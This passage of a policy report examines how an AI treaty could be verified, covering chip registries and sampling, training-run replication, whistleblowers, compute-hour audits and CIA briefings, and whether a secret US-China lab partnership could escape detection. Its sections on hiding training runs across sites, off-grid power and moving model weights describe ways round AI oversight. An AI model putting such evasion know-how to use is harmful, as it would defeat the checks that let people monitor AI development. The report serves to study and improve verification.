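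Scher and Thiergart would rather track the chips than search for the buildings, because fewer than 20 factories make advanced AI chips. Inspectors would record each chip at the factory and later ask owners to show them a random sample. If 1% of the chips are missing, checking 300 gives a 95% chance of finding at least one gap:

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%

Small diversions are much harder to find this way. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia shipped nearly 4 million data center chips in 2023. If 2,048 of those had gone to a secret project, inspectors would need to check almost 6,000 chips for the same 95% chance of finding at least one of them. The location checks proposed in Congress would make inspections cheaper, but neither method would cover smuggled chips that nobody had registered.

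Inspections have worked in other fields, such as nuclear arms control, where the New START treaty let the United States and Russia each inspect the other's nuclear forces up to 18 times a year. Inspectors could count chips in a similar way, but they wouldn't learn from the count what the chips had been computing.

A chip with the right security features could sign a certificate that records which code and data produced a model. Baker and colleagues think this could eventually be the most precise method, but they doubt that current chips are secure enough. They cite Intel's report of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in related security technology made by Intel and its competitor AMD. Manufacturers can't repair some flaws after a chip leaves the factory, and replacing 4 million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

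Inspectors could instead repeat part of the training on their own equipment. The lab would save the model's weights at regular intervals, and the inspectors would pick one interval at random. A computer that both sides trusted would then rerun that stretch with the declared code and data. If the result did not roughly match the next set of saved weights, the lab's account would be in doubt. A lab might still forge a consistent set of records, and researchers had no complete defense against this when Baker and colleagues wrote.

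The methods that rely on people are the easiest to start. Large models need large teams. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, and Google's on the first Gemini lists 1,254. A whistleblower program could show employees what their company had declared and ask whether anything was missing. If inspectors regularly met all the staff, a meeting would not reveal who had talked.

Rewards for whistleblowers can also help. In 2016 three whistleblowers told American regulators that the bank Merrill Lynch was misusing customers' money, which led to a $415 million settlement. Wasil and colleagues report that the three shared $83 million.

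Baker and colleagues expect these methods to weaken as AI does more of the engineering, because fewer people will know what a lab is doing. They suggest training these AI systems to report violations. A lab could remove that behavior, but the people who removed it would know about the deception.

### Would these methods reveal a shared project?

All three papers are about catching countries that break an agreement, for example by training too large a model or hiding a data center. Two labs could cooperate secretly without doing either. An American lab could train a model in its own data center, declare the run accurately and pass every inspection, while a Chinese lab secretly helped design the training and received a copy of the weights.

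Most of the methods in the table would miss this. Satellites would show a known data center, the chip count would be correct, and the power use would match the declared work. Tests that protect a lab's secrets could make the problem worse, because under some designs inspectors learn only whether the model passed. They would not see the partner's name even if it appeared throughout the code.

Training records would help if the labs had divided the work. If a Chinese lab pre-trained a model and an American lab finished it, the American lab's records would begin with weights it did not produce. Inspectors would have a good lead if they asked where those weights came from, but a rule about the size of a training run might not require them to ask.

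A transfer of model weights would be easy to miss. DeepSeek-V3's weights take up about 700 gigabytes, which an ordinary one-gigabit-per-second connection could send in about an hour and a half. An engineer could also carry them across a border on a pocket-sized drive.

Interviews, whistleblowers, financial records and intelligence services are more likely to reveal a partnership, because they can show who worked with whom. But Baker and colleagues are also unsure how effective the methods that rely on people would be. A country could therefore comply fully with a well-verified AI treaty while one of its labs had a secret foreign partner.

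The chance of detection also depends on whether the governments are involved. If the labs were hiding the project from Washington and Beijing, both governments would have a reason to look for it and could compare what they found. If the governments had sponsored the project, the officials with the power to inspect the labs would be keeping it secret. Inspectors from a third country might be more independent, but they could visit only the sites the two governments opened to them.

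### How large a training run could hide?

DeepSeek reported training V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips for a total of 2.788 million chip-hours. That is 1,361 hours per chip, or about 57 days. Each chip draws up to 700 watts, so the chips alone drew at most about 1.4 megawatts.

Servers, networking and other equipment add to this. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 5,000 of Nvidia's similar H100 chips need about 6 megawatts in total. At that rate, V3's cluster needed about 2.5 megawatts.

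Labs rarely say how many chips they use for a frontier model, so figures for 2026 are rough. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts pre-training at tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, and Baker and colleagues wrote that frontier development was already near hundreds of thousands in early 2025. The table's examples assume 100,000 and 300,000 chips similar to the H100.

| Training run | Chips | Power, about | Could it hide? |
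|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 in 2024 | 2,048 | 2.5 megawatts | Easily |
| One site in a divided run | 5,000 | 6 megawatts | Probably |
| Smaller frontier run in 2026 | 100,000 | 130 megawatts | Hard to hide at one site |
| Larger frontier run in 2026 | 300,000 | 390 megawatts | Very hard to hide at one site |

A site the size of V3's would not stand out. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that about 500 data centers worldwide could already draw more than 10 megawatts. A 130-megawatt site is much more conspicuous, although a government could in principle power one off the grid with the kind of reactor it uses in warships.

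Splitting the work across sites would make even a frontier training run less conspicuous. Scher and Thiergart describe 100,000 chips spread over 20 sites of 5,000 each, and think a nation that had the chips could hide each site. They add that a country determined to cheat could easily afford a 30% increase in cost. Private labs would find this harder, since they would have to hide the leases, electricity contracts and maintenance crews for 20 sites.

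A lab that owns large data centers wouldn't need a secret site. With 100,000 chips as fast as DeepSeek's, it could in theory repeat the whole V3 training run in 28 hours. Outsiders would see a data center running at its usual capacity.

The best way to look for such a run is to account for all the computing. If records explain every hour that a lab's chips worked, no time is left for a secret project. A site with 100,000 chips has 876 million chip-hours available in a year:

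100,000 chips × 8,760 hours = 876 million chip-hours

If auditors can account for 95% of the chip-hours available in a year at a site with 100,000 chips, the remaining 5% is about 44 million chip-hours, enough for nearly 16 training runs the size of DeepSeek-V3's. To rule out even one such run, they would have to account for more than 99.6% of the site's computing. But an audit that accounts for 95% should catch a frontier run that used all 100,000 chips for 90 days, because that run would take 216 million chip-hours, about a quarter of the year's total.

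Auditors could come close to proving a narrow claim, such as "this lab did not use this data center for an undeclared frontier run in 2026." They would still need to check whether the declared runs had a hidden partner and whether the lab had rented chips elsewhere.

Smaller runs are also becoming more useful. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by about two-thirds each year. If that pace held for two years after V3, a lab could match V3 with about 310,000 chip-hours, or 256 chips running for 50 days. V3 is no longer a frontier model, so such a run would not produce a frontier model from scratch, but it could test a new training method or improve a model that one of the partners already had.

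### A few researchers exchanging ideas

Cooperation is hardest to rule out when it requires no unusual computing. Two researchers who met in graduate school could discuss an unpublished training method over dinner, and each could then try it at work as part of an ordinary experiment. Chip counts, power sensors and satellite images would not reveal that exchange.

A leak is unlikely to expose such an exchange either. Even at the higher of the leak rates Grimes estimated from past scandals, a secret shared by ten people has only about a 2% chance of coming out in ten years. Someone who initially saw a 10% chance that an exchange was taking place should still put it at about 9.8% after a decade without a leak.

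The sweeping claim that no such exchange has ever happened is probably false. As an illustration, imagine 10,000 pairs of friends or former colleagues who work on AI in the two countries. If each pair has a 0.1% chance of secretly trading an unpublished idea in a given year, the chance that none of them does is:

0.999^10,000 ≈ 0.00005

The probability of no exchange in a year is about 1 in 22,000. If the chance for each pair is ten times lower, the probability of at least one exchange is still about 63%. The numbers are invented, and the pairs would not behave independently, but the conclusion holds under large changes to both assumptions.

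To find these exchanges, investigators would have to read the private messages of thousands of people, nearly all of them innocent. Interviews would be less intrusive, but they work only if the people involved are bad at lying. Baker and colleagues note that better lie detectors would help but advise against developing them because governments could abuse them.

A lab can reduce the risk by limiting who knows its most valuable methods. This also makes a leak easier to investigate, since fewer people could be responsible, but the lab still can't prove that none of them talked.

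### What intelligence services may see

Intelligence services can search places that inspectors can't enter. On December 8, 2026, the Washington Post reported that the CIA had begun giving leading American AI companies some top-secret intelligence on Chinese AI work. The newspaper cited one current and two former US officials, according to TechSpot's *The CIA is now briefing OpenAI, Anthropic and Google* (2026).

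A new CIA unit reportedly runs the briefings, which cover where Chinese developers are advancing or struggling and which American technologies Chinese spies are trying to get. Two of the officials, one of them still in government, said the recipients include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's AI company. The Post could not confirm which of these companies took part or how detailed the material was. The CIA declined to comment, and the companies declined or did not respond.

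Stan (2026), in *China ‘gravely concerned’ by report of CIA intelligence for US AI labs*, says The Next Web had not independently verified the story. The later coverage therefore relies on the three officials the Post cited. Stan also notes that the Post disclosed a content partnership with OpenAI, one of the companies the officials named.

The briefings would be a change of policy. The CIA has long avoided stealing foreign companies' secrets to help particular American businesses, and orders from Presidents Obama and Biden limited such spying. The CIA would not tell the Post how the briefings fit with Biden's order, according to TechSpot. The agency has always been allowed to study other countries' technological progress, so whether the briefings fit with the order may depend on whether it gives the labs general analysis or a Chinese company's trade secrets.

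A senior CIA official had already spoken publicly about spying on Chinese companies. *CIA seeks to use all aspects of spying against China* (2026), an opinion piece in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports deputy director Michael Ellis's view, from remarks on September 8, that information held by Chinese AI, chip and biotechnology companies can count as intelligence. The piece quotes little of what he said, and the newspaper has an obvious interest in making the CIA look aggressive, but the remarks are consistent with the Post's later report.

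The next day, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning responded to that report, saying that Beijing was "gravely concerned." She accused American intelligence agencies of having "stolen trade secrets from other countries" but gave no examples (China's Foreign Ministry, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on December 9, 2026*, 2026). She also said that China would protect its companies' rights, but announced no countermeasures.

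If the CIA is watching Chinese labs closely enough to tell which of their efforts are struggling, it might notice an American partner. It would be less likely to learn what that partner was doing at home. US law restricts CIA spying on Americans and leaves most domestic investigations to the FBI, so the evidence might be split between the two agencies.

The briefings are also weak evidence that the CIA does not suspect the labs it briefs. Officials would be very unlikely to give top-secret material about China to a company they thought was secretly working with a Chinese lab, because an employee with a secret Chinese contact could pass on what the CIA had learned. But the list of participants is unconfirmed, and the officials who run the briefings might not know about every investigation.

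The public learns much less from intelligence agencies' silence than the agencies learn from their own searches. Suppose the agencies would find a real joint project 60% of the time, and the public would hear about 20% of the projects they found. An official who initially put the chance of a project at 10% could lower that estimate to about 4% after learning that the agencies had looked and found nothing. The public would have only a 12% chance of hearing about a real project this way, so a member of the public who also started at 10% and heard nothing could lower the estimate only to about 9%.

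The current official told the Post that Congress knew about the briefings. Members of the intelligence committees could therefore ask whether the CIA and the FBI had ever looked for a secret partnership between American and Chinese labs. A public statement that the agencies had found nothing would be most useful if it included where they had looked and what they would probably have missed.
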